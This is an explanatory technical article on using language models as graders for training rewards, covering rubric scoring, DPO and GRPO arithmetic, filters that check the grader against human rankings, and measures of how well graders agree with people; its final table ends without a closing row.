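# Language models as graders for training rewards: agreement with human rankings and the filtering of their scores

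## How a language model's grade becomes a training reward

A large language model can grade text. Given a question, an answer and a description of what a good answer contains, it writes a short assessment and then a numerical grade. Developers use these grades to compare finished systems, which otherwise requires human raters or crude counts of the words an answer shares with a reference text. They can also use the grades in training, either as rewards or to choose which examples another model learns from. Researchers call the grading model an LLM-as-a-judge, or judge, and the model that learns from the grades the policy.

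Researchers can't look up the true grade of a piece of advice, so they check whether a judge model's scores rank responses in the same order as human raters did. Some developers also discard training data where the judge and the human raters disagree.

### From four responses to four numbers

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator, and the policy writes four responses, A, B, C and D. A program then calls the judge once for each response, giving it the user's question, that response and a rubric that states the grading criteria.

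Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a rubric that adds up points. A response earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way, a fourth for being clear and well organised in the manner of an AI assistant, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. The judge has to write a rationale of at most 100 words for its total, then close with the word "Score" and the number. Because a language model writes from left to right, a rationale that comes before the number can influence it. A few lines of code then find the closing phrase and store the number after it, and only that number is used for the reward.

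That step can fail if the judge writes "four out of five" where the code expects a digit. The benchmark *GIM* (2026) therefore requires its judges to answer in a fixed data format, which rules out such failures. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) prompts its judge for only a whole number from 0 to 100, with no rationale.

The same judge can also give the same response different scores on different calls. Yuan and colleagues called their judge three times and averaged the scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another common method, setting the judge's sampling temperature to zero so that it always picks its most probable next word. This makes the score more repeatable, though it can still be wrong.

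If the judge gives A a 4, B a 1, C a 5 and D a 4, then A and D are tied, and the scores don't rank either above the other.

These are pointwise scores, because the judge saw one response at a time. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, also lists judging three or more responses in a single call. Judges that see several responses at once are sensitive to their order, and the usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the answers conflict. Pointwise scoring avoids this problem because, as *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out, the reward does not depend on the other responses or their order. The paper also notes that a pairwise judge assigns no value to a single response. Pointwise scoring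 needs fewer calls as well, with eight for eight responses, compared with 28 to judge every pair once and 56 to judge every pair in both orders.

### Three uses of the number

The simplest way to use the scores is to build a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Yuan and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and dropped the pair if the two scores were equal. For the bread question, C becomes the chosen response and B the rejected one, while A and D are left out.

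The policy can learn from such pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. For each pair, training lowers the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

Here π(C) is the probability that the policy gives to response C, and π_ref(C) is the probability from a frozen copy of the policy, usually the version from before DPO began. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the policy to the frozen copy. When the policy and its copy are still identical, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the policy shifts probability towards C relative to B. (Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, B's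 further than C's.)

DPO uses only the label for which response is better, so it makes no distinction between a pair with scores of 5 and 1 and a pair with scores of 4 and 3. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently orders against the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but a wrong label gives the most weight to pairs that the policy had ordered correctly, which is a good reason for concern about mislabelled pairs.

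In reinforcement learning the score itself is the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each response with its siblings from the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean. For the bread question:

- The scores are 4, 1, 5 and 4, so the mean is 3.5.
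- The differences from the mean are 0.5, −2.5, 1.5 and 0.5.
- Their squares add up to 9. Dividing by four gives 2.25, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 1.5.
- The results, called advantages, are 0.33 for A, −1.67 for B, 1.00 for C and 0.33 for D.

Software that divides by three instead of four produces slightly smaller advantages in the same proportions. Every word of a response receives that response's advantage. The update makes the wording of C more likely, A and D a little more likely, and B much less likely. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for moving away from a reference model keep the change small.

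This arithmetic cancels some of the judge's errors and magnifies others. If the judge gives every response one point too many, the advantages don't change, because the mean also rises by one point. But dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small gaps. If the scores are 4, 4, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is only 0.43 and the 5 gets an advantage of 1.73, well above the 1.00 that a 5 earned in the bread example. If the judge gave that extra point arbitrarily, training still reinforces the response as strongly as if it were better. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division for this kind of reason. If all four responses get a 4, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) accordingly calls for scores that differ whenever responses differ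 in quality, and for partial credit rather than only pass or fail.

Recent systems often split the grade into parts before using it as a reward. *ActReview* (2026), which trains a model to write peer reviews, has a separate rubric for each example. The judge gives 1 to 5 points for each requirement in the rubric. The code then rescales the points to a range from 0 to 1 and combines them according to the requirements' weights.

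Developers can also use the score to filter existing examples. They might keep only the responses that scored 4 or more and train the policy to imitate them. Or they might have the judge score both responses in a preference pair that people have already labelled, and keep the pair only if the scores agree with the label. Li and colleagues mention filtering training data as one of the jobs researchers now give language models, and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) presents a rubric score that can validate preference pairs and serve as a reinforcement learning reward without modification.

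### Why developers use judges, and what a reward model does instead

An obvious reason to use a language model instead of human graders is price. Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. At those rates, 100,000 labels would cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a language model.

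Speed matters as much, because GRPO needs a score for every response before it can update the policy. Human preference data arrives too slowly for that. According to Lambert, a typical contract delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers in high-demand areas such as mathematics have to book weeks ahead. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on 12,000 prompts with eight responses each, so one pass through the data required 96,000 scores. They compared three judging formats elsewhere in the paper but found only pointwise rating applicable to these runs.

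Some tasks have no checkable answer. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot tell whether a proposal for a museum exhibit conveys a sense of mystery. Lambert gives a rubric for such a request. A language model can try to grade both its nearly mechanical criteria (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and those that are matters of taste, such as engaging language.

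A judge's scores can still be inaccurate. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with at most eight billion parameters on RewardBench2, a benchmark in which the judge must find the best of four responses. With pointwise rating, the models averaged 17.3%, below the 25% expected from random picking, though tied scores may partly explain the shortfall. Larger judges do much better but need more compute, and calls to the scorer often use most of the available compute already. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. The scattered mistakes of many human raters partly cancel out, but a single model can repeat the same mistake throughout its scores.

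A reward model is the older way to score responses for training. In the standard design described by Rafailov and colleagues, developers add a final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number for a response. They then train it on preference pairs to give the chosen response the higher number. They assume that the gap between two numbers determines how often people prefer one response to the other. If the numbers are equal, people should choose each response half the time, and if one is higher by 1, they should choose it about 73% of the time. Only gaps matter, so a reward of 2.3 means nothing by itself, whereas a judge's score of 4 refers to a line in the rubric.

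A developer can change a judge's criteria by editing the prompt, while changing how a reward model scores responses normally takes new preference pairs and more training. But reward models rarely produce ties, because they output fine-grained decimals, and Lambert reports that judges tend to score lower than reward models on the benchmarks built for reward models. A language model trained specifically to judge is closer to a reward model, though it still gives its verdict as text.

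### Human rankings and pairwise accuracy

In a human ranking, people order two or more responses to the same prompt, whereas a rating gives each response its own number. According to Lambert, developers mostly train on rankings. Even when raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", developers commonly keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. The chosen response may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the alternative.

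A ranking of two responses contains one pair, a ranking of four contains six, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs that the judge orders the same way people did. Suppose people rank the four bread responses A, C, D, B, from best to worst.

| Pair | People preferred | Judge's scores | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 4 and 1 | Yes |
| A and C | A | 4 and 5 | No |
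| A and D | A | 4 and 4 | Tie |
| B and C | C | 1 and 5 | Yes |
| B and D | D | 1 and 4 | Yes |
| C and D | C | 5 and 4 | Yes |

The judge orders four of the six pairs as people did, for a pairwise accuracy of 67%. Random guessing would average 50%. The 67% figure gives no credit for the tied pair. Leaving that pair out raises the accuracy to four out of five, or 80%, and giving it half credit raises it to 75%. Published accuracies are comparable only if the researchers counted ties the same way.

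The figure also does not translate directly into the quality of the training signal. The DPO recipe above used only the pair C and B, which people rank in the same order as the judge, so the judge's mistake about A and C did no harm. The mistake does matter in GRPO, where C's advantage is three times A's even though people liked A best.

### Filtering verdicts and filtering pairs

When the judge and people disagree about which of a pair is better, either may be wrong. Some developers have built filters on the assumption that the judge is wrong, and others on the assumption that the people are. For example, between A and C, people chose A but the judge gave C the higher score.

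A developer who wants a better judge trusts the human ranking over the judge's scores. The judge's written verdicts on A and C, each a rationale with a number, are then bad examples of grading. The developer deletes them, keeps the human label, and trains the judge on verdicts whose scores match the human order. Yuan and colleagues selected training data for their judge this way. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) used the same method for one of its comparison models, keeping a judge's verdicts on two responses only if the chosen response had outscored the rejected one.

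A developer who wants a better policy may trust the judge over the human label and remove the preference pair from the policy's training data. Alternatively, the developer can flip the pair, swapping the labels so that C becomes the chosen response and A the rejected one. Neither removing nor flipping the pair trains the judge.

Both procedures can use an agreement filter, which keeps an example only if the judge's scores order the responses as the human ranking does. A and D tie, so a strict filter discards the pair even though the judge's scores don't contradict the human ranking. Flipping can't resolve a tie because there is no order to reverse.

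Filtering verdicts passes the raters' mistakes on to the judge, whereas the policy picks up the judge's biases when the judge is used to filter pairs. Lambert notes that models such as GPT-4 have a known bias towards long answers. A filter built on such a judge would tend to delete the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so the remaining data would overstate people's preference for length.

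## Training recipes that keep a judge's output only when it matches the human ranking

Training a judge requires examples of good grading, but people have written few. Public datasets contain many responses that people ranked, but not a score and rationale for each. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a model write the scores and rationales, and kept only those that matched the human rankings. The recipe dates from 2024 and its models are far behind today's, but later researchers have reused its prompt, filter and data.

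### From ranked replies to judge data

The rankings came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote and ranked the assistant's replies. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 English examples with top-ranked replies. This baseline model then wrote the verdicts.

For the verdicts they used other Open Assistant prompts, each with several ranked replies. The baseline model received one reply at a time inside the additive grading prompt, and wrote a rationale and a score. Its rubric is the five-point one from the bread example, and the full wording makes some allowances. A reply can earn the first point even if it is incomplete or partly off topic, the second without resolving the question, and the third even if it reads like a blog post or a search result. The fourth point, for a reply in the voice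 of an AI assistant, tolerates slight flaws in clarity, conciseness or focus. Only the fifth makes no such allowance. (The prompt also tells the judge to draw on web search, which the model could not do.)

Yuan and colleagues print one of the resulting examples, in which a volunteer answered the question "Who are you?" as an enthusiastic human posing as an assistant. The judge gave the reply only one point, for relevance, partly because it did not take an AI assistant's perspective. The rubric suits the data poorly here, since people wrote every reply and its fourth point is for sounding like an AI.

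Yuan and colleagues then accepted verdicts if their scores put the replies in the same order as the human ranking. Under a strict reading, this rule would discard all four verdicts on the bread question, even an accurate one on B, because the judge scored C above A and tied A with D. Yuan and colleagues state the rule in one sentence and don't explain how they treated ties or partly correct rankings. A strict rule would also favour prompts with only two replies, because two scores are more likely than four to fall in the right order, sometimes by chance.

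Many of the accepted verdicts had a score of 4. A model trained on these verdicts can do well by always giving a 4, so Yuan and colleagues discarded some of the verdicts with the most common score. That left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for evaluation. Both the conference version and the 2025 revision of the paper give these counts.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B again, on the 3,200 question-and-answer examples and the judge examples together. The extra task did not harm its answers. In a comparison that GPT-4 judged, the new model won 30.5% of the time, the baseline won 30.9%, and the rest were ties.

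This round 1 model wrote responses to new prompts and scored them itself, which gave 3,964 preference pairs for DPO. The resulting round 2 model produced 6,942 pairs for round 3. Neither round added any judge examples. GPT-4 rated round 2 better than round 1 in 55.5% of cases and worse in 11.7%, and rated round 3 better than round 2 in 47.7% and worse in 12.5%. The responses also grew longer each round, which may account for part of the higher ratings. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve.

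### Agreement with people, round by round

Yuan and colleagues measured each model's scores against held-out human rankings.

| Measure | Baseline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Prompts with the whole ranking correct | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Replies scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
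| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

The last two rows measure how well two orderings match, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match. In its simplest form, Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

Pairwise accuracy rose most, by 13.6 points, when the judge examples were added to the training data. It rose another 3 points over the next two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also judges better. But the prompts had 2.85 ranked replies on average, so the 541 evaluation examples cover only about 190 prompts, and chance could explain much of the 3-point rise.

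The rows are also hard to reconcile unless the judge gave many ties. If the round 3 judge had ordered 81.7% of all pairs correctly, it could have reversed at most 18.3%, and tau would be at least 0.63 instead of 0.32. Yuan and colleagues most likely left tied pairs out of the pairwise accuracy. In that case, the judge gave tied scores to at least about half of the pairs, and the 81.7% covers only the rest. Frequent ties would also explain why the judge got the whole ranking right for only one prompt in seven.

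The wording of the prompt mattered more than any round of training. An older prompt also used a five-point scale, but it described five levels of quality and asked the judge to choose one. Level 3, for instance, was for a complete and helpful reply that doesn't sound like an AI assistant. The baseline's pairwise accuracy was 26.6% with this prompt and 65.1% with the additive one. Its Spearman correlation with the older prompt was −0.18, so it tended to reverse the human order, and ties can't fully explain the low accuracy. Yuan and colleagues think the model struggled to break a multiple-choice question into separate checks, which the additive prompt does for it. They compared the two prompts on only one lightly trained model.

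### A run without the filter

To test the judge examples, Yuan and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had not been trained on them. This model did not always give its score in the required format, and when it did, the score was usually 4. Responses with equal scores can't form a pair, so the model produced only 541 preference pairs in the first round of DPO and 429 in the second. The resulting policies beat the baseline but performed much worse than those trained with the judge examples.

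Training on the judge examples clearly helped, but Yuan and colleagues report no run on unfiltered verdicts, so the result doesn't show that the agreement filter helped. The untrained judge missed the required format and gave too many 4s. Practice with the format and removing some of the 4s from the training data might fix both problems without any human ranking. Training on 1,630 randomly drawn verdicts, with the 4s reduced in the same way, would have isolated the filter's effect.

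They also tested another way of filtering by score, fine-tuning the model on 11,254 of its own responses that the judge had given a perfect 5, without using preference pairs. The fine-tuned model did no better than the baseline, winning 29% of comparisons to the baseline's 30%.

### Learning from the rejected verdicts

In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a judge, Con-J, that compares two responses, writes a rationale and names the better one. They kept its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones. They started from the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2-7B-Instruct and used about 120,000 human-labelled pairs for text creation and 50,000 each for mathematics and code.

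The model judges each pair of responses eight times. A verdict is positive if it picks the response that people chose, and negative if it picks the other one or neither. Ye and colleagues match positive verdicts with negative ones, up to four matches per prompt, and train on them with DPO, using the positive verdict as the chosen text and the negative one as the rejected text.

When all eight verdicts favour the same response, Ye and colleagues can't pair a correct verdict with an incorrect one. They then give the model a hint about which response is better and ask for a verdict that agrees with it. They do this once with the correct hint and once with the wrong one, which gives them a pair for any prompt.

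Some versions of the judge were trained without parts of the method, and each version was tested on how often it picked the response that people had chosen.

| Version | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Trained on correct verdicts only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Trained without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Full method | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

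The second row is close to the recipe in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which also discards verdicts that contradict the human ranking and trains the model to imitate the rest. Here Qwen2-7B-Instruct gained less than two points in every subject, compared with 13.6 points for Llama 2 in the older experiment. One plausible reason is that Qwen2-7B-Instruct had already been through extensive instruction training, while the Llama 2 baseline had seen 3,200 examples and had trouble with the format and the scale. If so, much of Llama 2's gain may have come from learning how to grade at all. The two experiments also differ in data and in the form of the verdict, so the comparison is only suggestive.

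Ye and colleagues suggest the result was weak because a model that only imitates correct verdicts can learn their shared wording without learning when each verdict applies. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is correct for one pair of answers, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for another. Training that contrasts a correct verdict with an incorrect one for the same pair focuses on the difference between them.

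A conventional reward model trained on the same labels scored 69.4%, 84.8% and 69.4%, so the judge that writes verdicts clearly outperformed it only in text creation.

### The filter on other models

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* used a larger model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, to score both responses in human-labelled Open Assistant pairs. The researchers then trained two versions of Mistral 7B on 2,000 verdicts that matched the human ranking. This lets the small model learn from a better grader, while the human labels screen out some of that grader's mistakes.

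The resulting judges did poorly on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known labels. Excluding ties, the judge built on the base version of Mistral ordered about 50% of the pairs correctly, no better than guessing, and the one built on the Instruct version about 60%. The Instruct version also served as its own policy through three rounds of DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 16% to 28%, but its responses nearly doubled in length. Corrected for length, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% after one round but fell to 24.0% after three. The researchers built these judges as a comparison for their own method, so they may have put less effort into tuning them.

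Their own method filters pairs by agreement between two judgments from the same model, without human rankings. A model trained with DPO contains a second, implicit judge, which ranks two responses by how much more likely training has made each one. In the comparison model built on the base version, this implicit judge and the written verdicts disagreed on about half of the pairs, the rate expected by chance. The new method trains the two to agree and uses a pair for DPO only if they do, though they can still agree on a mistake. Over three rounds, the base version's length-corrected win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. It reached 22.4% when the last round did not filter for agreement.

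*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used the original filtered data to fine-tune Llama 3 8B Instruct. There were no human labels for the new model's own responses, so the researchers compared its scores with GPT-4's judgments. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, agreement fell from 56.5% to 51.8% after fine-tuning, excluding ties. On pairs of each model's own highest- and lowest-scoring responses, it rose from 61.0% to 73.5%. The fall is small enough to be chance, and the rise is between two different sets of pairs, because each model's scores determined which pairs it was tested on. Neither result is strong evidence that the filtered examples help a model that already follows instructions well.

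### Right verdicts with poor rationales

All the recipes that use human labels share the weakness that their agreement filters check only the order of the scores or the choice of winner, and ignore the judge's reasoning. Suppose humans prefer response A to response B on a question about bread, and the judge gives A a 5 and B a 1 but justifies the 5 with a false claim about starch. The filter would keep both verdicts, and would also keep them if the scores were 2 and 1, even if A were an excellent answer.

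Fine-tuning then trains the judge to reproduce both the rationale and the score. The rationale can run to 100 words and the score is a single digit, so the judge mostly learns to imitate text that nobody has checked.

The hints in Con-J could make this worse, because a model that is told which response won may write a persuasive case for it without comparing the responses. But dropping the hints would lose 11 of the 19 points that the full method gained in text creation.

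Ye and colleagues studied how the rationales change during training. They took five versions of Con-J, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 matched verdicts, and had GPT-4o grade each rationale from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for consistency with the verdict. They left out questions on which GPT-4o disagreed with the human label. Correctness improved with more training, but consistency fell. Ye and colleagues suspect that the verdicts improved faster than the rationales because the human labels supervise only the verdicts.

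In one example, soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line. They average 350 metres a day for three days, and the question is how much they must build on each of the remaining two. The first response gives 700 metres and the second gives the correct answer, 475. Con-J chose the second response, but its rationale described the first as accurate and did not mention the arithmetic error. An agreement filter would keep this verdict as an example of good grading.

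A filter can also discard a correct verdict when the human label is wrong. Another question asks for the date 30 days before 12 August 2021. Con-J chose the response that gave 13 July, which is correct, but the paper lists this as an error because the human label was for 12 July. In training, a filter based on that label would discard Con-J's verdict, and Con-J's own method would also teach the model to avoid it. Ye and colleagues had a second annotator verify every label in their own datasets, but evidently this didn't catch every mistake.

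Rationales affect what a judge learns. Ye and colleagues biased the mathematics training data by having GPT-4o add a redundant rephrasing to the correct answers, which made the better answer longer. They then tested the judges on pairs with the opposite bias. When more than a third of the training data was biased, judges trained to write rationales were significantly less affected by it than judges trained to give only a verdict. With a similar bias in the style of the answers, the difference appeared when a fifth of the data was biased. On ordinary test pairs, judges with and without rationales were about equally accurate.

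In a second test, the untrained model picked the right response more often when it was given Con-J's rationales. This is weaker evidence that the reasoning was sound, because a rationale that praises one response reveals the verdict. Ye and colleagues leave open whether better rationales in the training data would produce more accurate verdicts.

### Judging one step at a time

Asking a model to judge smaller pieces of work can leave less room for bad reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to mathematics, where a solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps. The judge compares two candidates for the next step of a solution and explains its choice.

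No collection of comparisons between steps was available, so Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-72B to label single steps as good or bad, using an existing dataset of step labels. A search program proposed many possible next steps, and the labelling model picked the best and the worst. OpenAI's o1 then compared the two and wrote an explanation. The researchers kept o1's verdict only if it matched the labelling model's choice and stayed the same when they swapped the order of the steps. This filter checks agreement with another model instead of a human ranking.

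The filter left 4,679 examples, of which 500 were set aside for testing. (The paper gives the size of the training set as both 4,167 and 4,179, but only 4,179 fits the total.) Fine-tuning on the training set and on worked solutions raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge from 57.2% to 92.8%, and that of a 72-billion-parameter judge from 73.4% to 95.6%. These figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy, because the same filter had removed from the test set any pair of steps on which o1 disagreed with the labelling model or gave inconsistent judgments.

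The models also improved as policies. Over three rounds of DPO, the larger model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6%, while a comparison model that scored whole solutions fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. The smaller model gained 4.4 points, and its comparison model gained 1.2.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's judgments with human evaluation. Agreement was 0.88 when GPT-4o compared two steps and 0.32 when it scored a whole solution. The tasks differ in both the amount of text judged and whether the judge compares or scores, so the gap can't be attributed to text length alone.

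### Having the model judge its own judgments

A more direct remedy is to grade the verdicts, including their rationales. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, one model writes responses, scores them, and then assesses its own scoring as a "meta-judge". The process uses no human rankings after the initial fine-tuning on the filtered Open Assistant verdicts.

For each prompt, the model writes seven responses and judges each one 11 times. The average of the 11 scores decides which responses become preference pairs. To train the judge, the researchers take the response whose scores varied the most, since its judgments were least certain. The meta-judge receives two of the verdicts on that response, along with the rubric, and explains which one applies the rubric more accurately. It compares every pair of verdicts in both orders. The researchers convert the results into Elo ratings, as used in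 chess, and use the highest- and lowest-rated verdicts as a pair for DPO. They drop pairs in which the chosen verdict is too long, because the meta-judge also favours length.

With the meta-judge, the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds, compared with 35.5% for a version that differed only in not training the judge. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 was also higher in most comparisons. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds.

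The meta-judge did not become a reliable check on the reasoning, however. When two verdicts gave different scores, it initially chose the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training, this rose to 98%, so the rationales had little influence on its choice. It also chose the first verdict more often, in 68% of comparisons, up from 44%.

The judge learned from these choices, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. It also began giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two of four rounds, and they cite the position bias as an obstacle to further progress in the third.

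## Studies that compare judge scores with human rankings

Pairwise accuracy measures only whether a judge puts two responses in the same order as people do. Researchers who compare judges with people also use correlations and several measures of agreement, and the same scores can be perfect on one measure and worse than chance on another.

### What the measures count

Suppose people rate four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives the same responses 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge's scores put the responses in the right order, but each score is one point too high.

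| Measure | Use | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | Does the same with ranks instead of scores, for scales whose steps may be uneven | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau | Weighs pairs in the same order against pairs in the opposite order; the version called tau-b corrects for ties | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation | Shows whether raters give the same scores, and penalizes scores that are uniformly too high or too low | 0.77 |
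| Krippendorff's alpha | Measures agreement among any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | Shows how often two raters give identical verdicts, beyond what chance would produce | −0.23 |

These values use the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation (a looser version ignores constant differences between raters) and the version of alpha for ordered scales. Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6.

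The right measure depends on how a developer uses the scores. In GRPO, a constant extra point does no harm, so correlation is the better measure. But a developer who keeps every response scored 4 or higher would keep two of these four using the judge's scores and only one using the human ratings.

Cohen's kappa needs a little more explanation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tests whether judges grade like people, gives the formula as

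$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where P_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters each approve 90% of responses at random, they agree 82% of the time. Raw agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17.

Correcting for chance can separate judges with similar raw agreement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts assessed each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' majority preference 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini. Gemini probably chose the side the experts usually favoured more often than GPT-5-Thinking did, which raises raw agreement even if a judge can't tell the cases apart.

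Plain kappa also treats a near miss as a complete disagreement. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2, and all three gave the same score to 55.8% of the answers. Many of the disagreements were between 1 and 2. Alpha, which gives partial credit for these, was 0.687. Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters, was lower. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa also give partial credit. In the example of the generous judge, one common weighting raises kappa from −0.23 to 0.71.

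### One correlation for a whole dataset

In training, a judge has to order responses to the same prompt. A correlation over a whole dataset also goes up when the judge gives higher scores on prompts that tend to get good answers, which is often easier than ordering responses to one prompt.

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with human scores even when the judge scores the worse answer higher on every question. For example, people might score two answers to an easy question 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question 0.4 and 0.3. If the judge gives the first two answers 80 and 90, and the other two 30 and 40, the correlation across all four answers is 0.92.

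Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separated these effects by splitting each score into a prompt average and a deviation from it:

$$S_{x,i} = \bar{S}_x + d_{x,i}$$

S is the score for response i to prompt x, S̄ is the average score of all responses to that prompt, and d is the deviation of S from that average. The within-prompt correlation is calculated only from the judge's deviations and the reference's deviations. For the two questions above, it is −1.

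Landesberg applied this to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models' answers. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the dataset and are not new human votes. Landesberg took them as given, so the results directly show agreement with the stored scores and only indirectly show agreement with people.

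GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores and a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, which leaves 26% and 19% within prompts. Agreement on the responses to each prompt therefore adds only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation. A judge with the same prompt averages that ordered each prompt's responses at random would still have reached about 0.41.

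Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to about 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied on 16%. When GPT-5 did give an order, it matched the reference 67.6% of the time. Half credit for ties brings that down to 55.2%, not far above guessing. (The effect of the number scale on ties is a subject of its own.)

Landesberg then asked how much a developer would gain by using the scores to pick the best of the four responses. The captured gain is

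$$\frac{\text{quality of the judge's pick} - \text{quality of a random pick}}{\text{quality of the best response} - \text{quality of a random pick}}$$

averaged over prompts in each of its terms. In Landesberg's example, four responses have a true quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74, so a perfect judge gains 0.16. If the judge ties all four, the developer has to pick at random and captures none of the gain.

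Pairwise accuracy can't replace this measure. With the same numbers, a judge that ranks the 0.70 response above the 0.90 one and gets every other pair right has a pairwise accuracy of 83%. But it picks the 0.70 response, which is worse than a random pick on average.

On the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

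### Asking for a comparison instead

GPT-5 may have seen differences that its scores didn't express. To test this, Landesberg took 7,000 pairs and compared the order implied by GPT-5's separate scores with its answer when it saw both responses together. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the captured gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On the pairs that had tied only in GPT-5's separate scores, it now nearly always gave an order, with 78.5% accuracy. So GPT-5 could often tell the responses apart, and pointwise scoring hid it. (Both captured gains are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response.)

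The advantage of comparisons disappeared in a stricter test, where the judge had to compare all six pairs among four responses and the developer picked the overall winner. Over 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini captured 26.2% of the gain with pointwise scores and 12.3% with comparisons. Over 40 prompts, GPT-5 captured 79.8% and 68.6%, respectively. GPT-5 captured only 21% on the main dataset, so the small test can't be typical of that dataset, but its results don't support a general rule that comparisons are better.

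Landesberg also tested five other judges on a 500-prompt sample. Three captured far more of the gain than GPT-5 had on the full 5,000 prompts, one slightly more, and one slightly less. All five are now well behind the newest models.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
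| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
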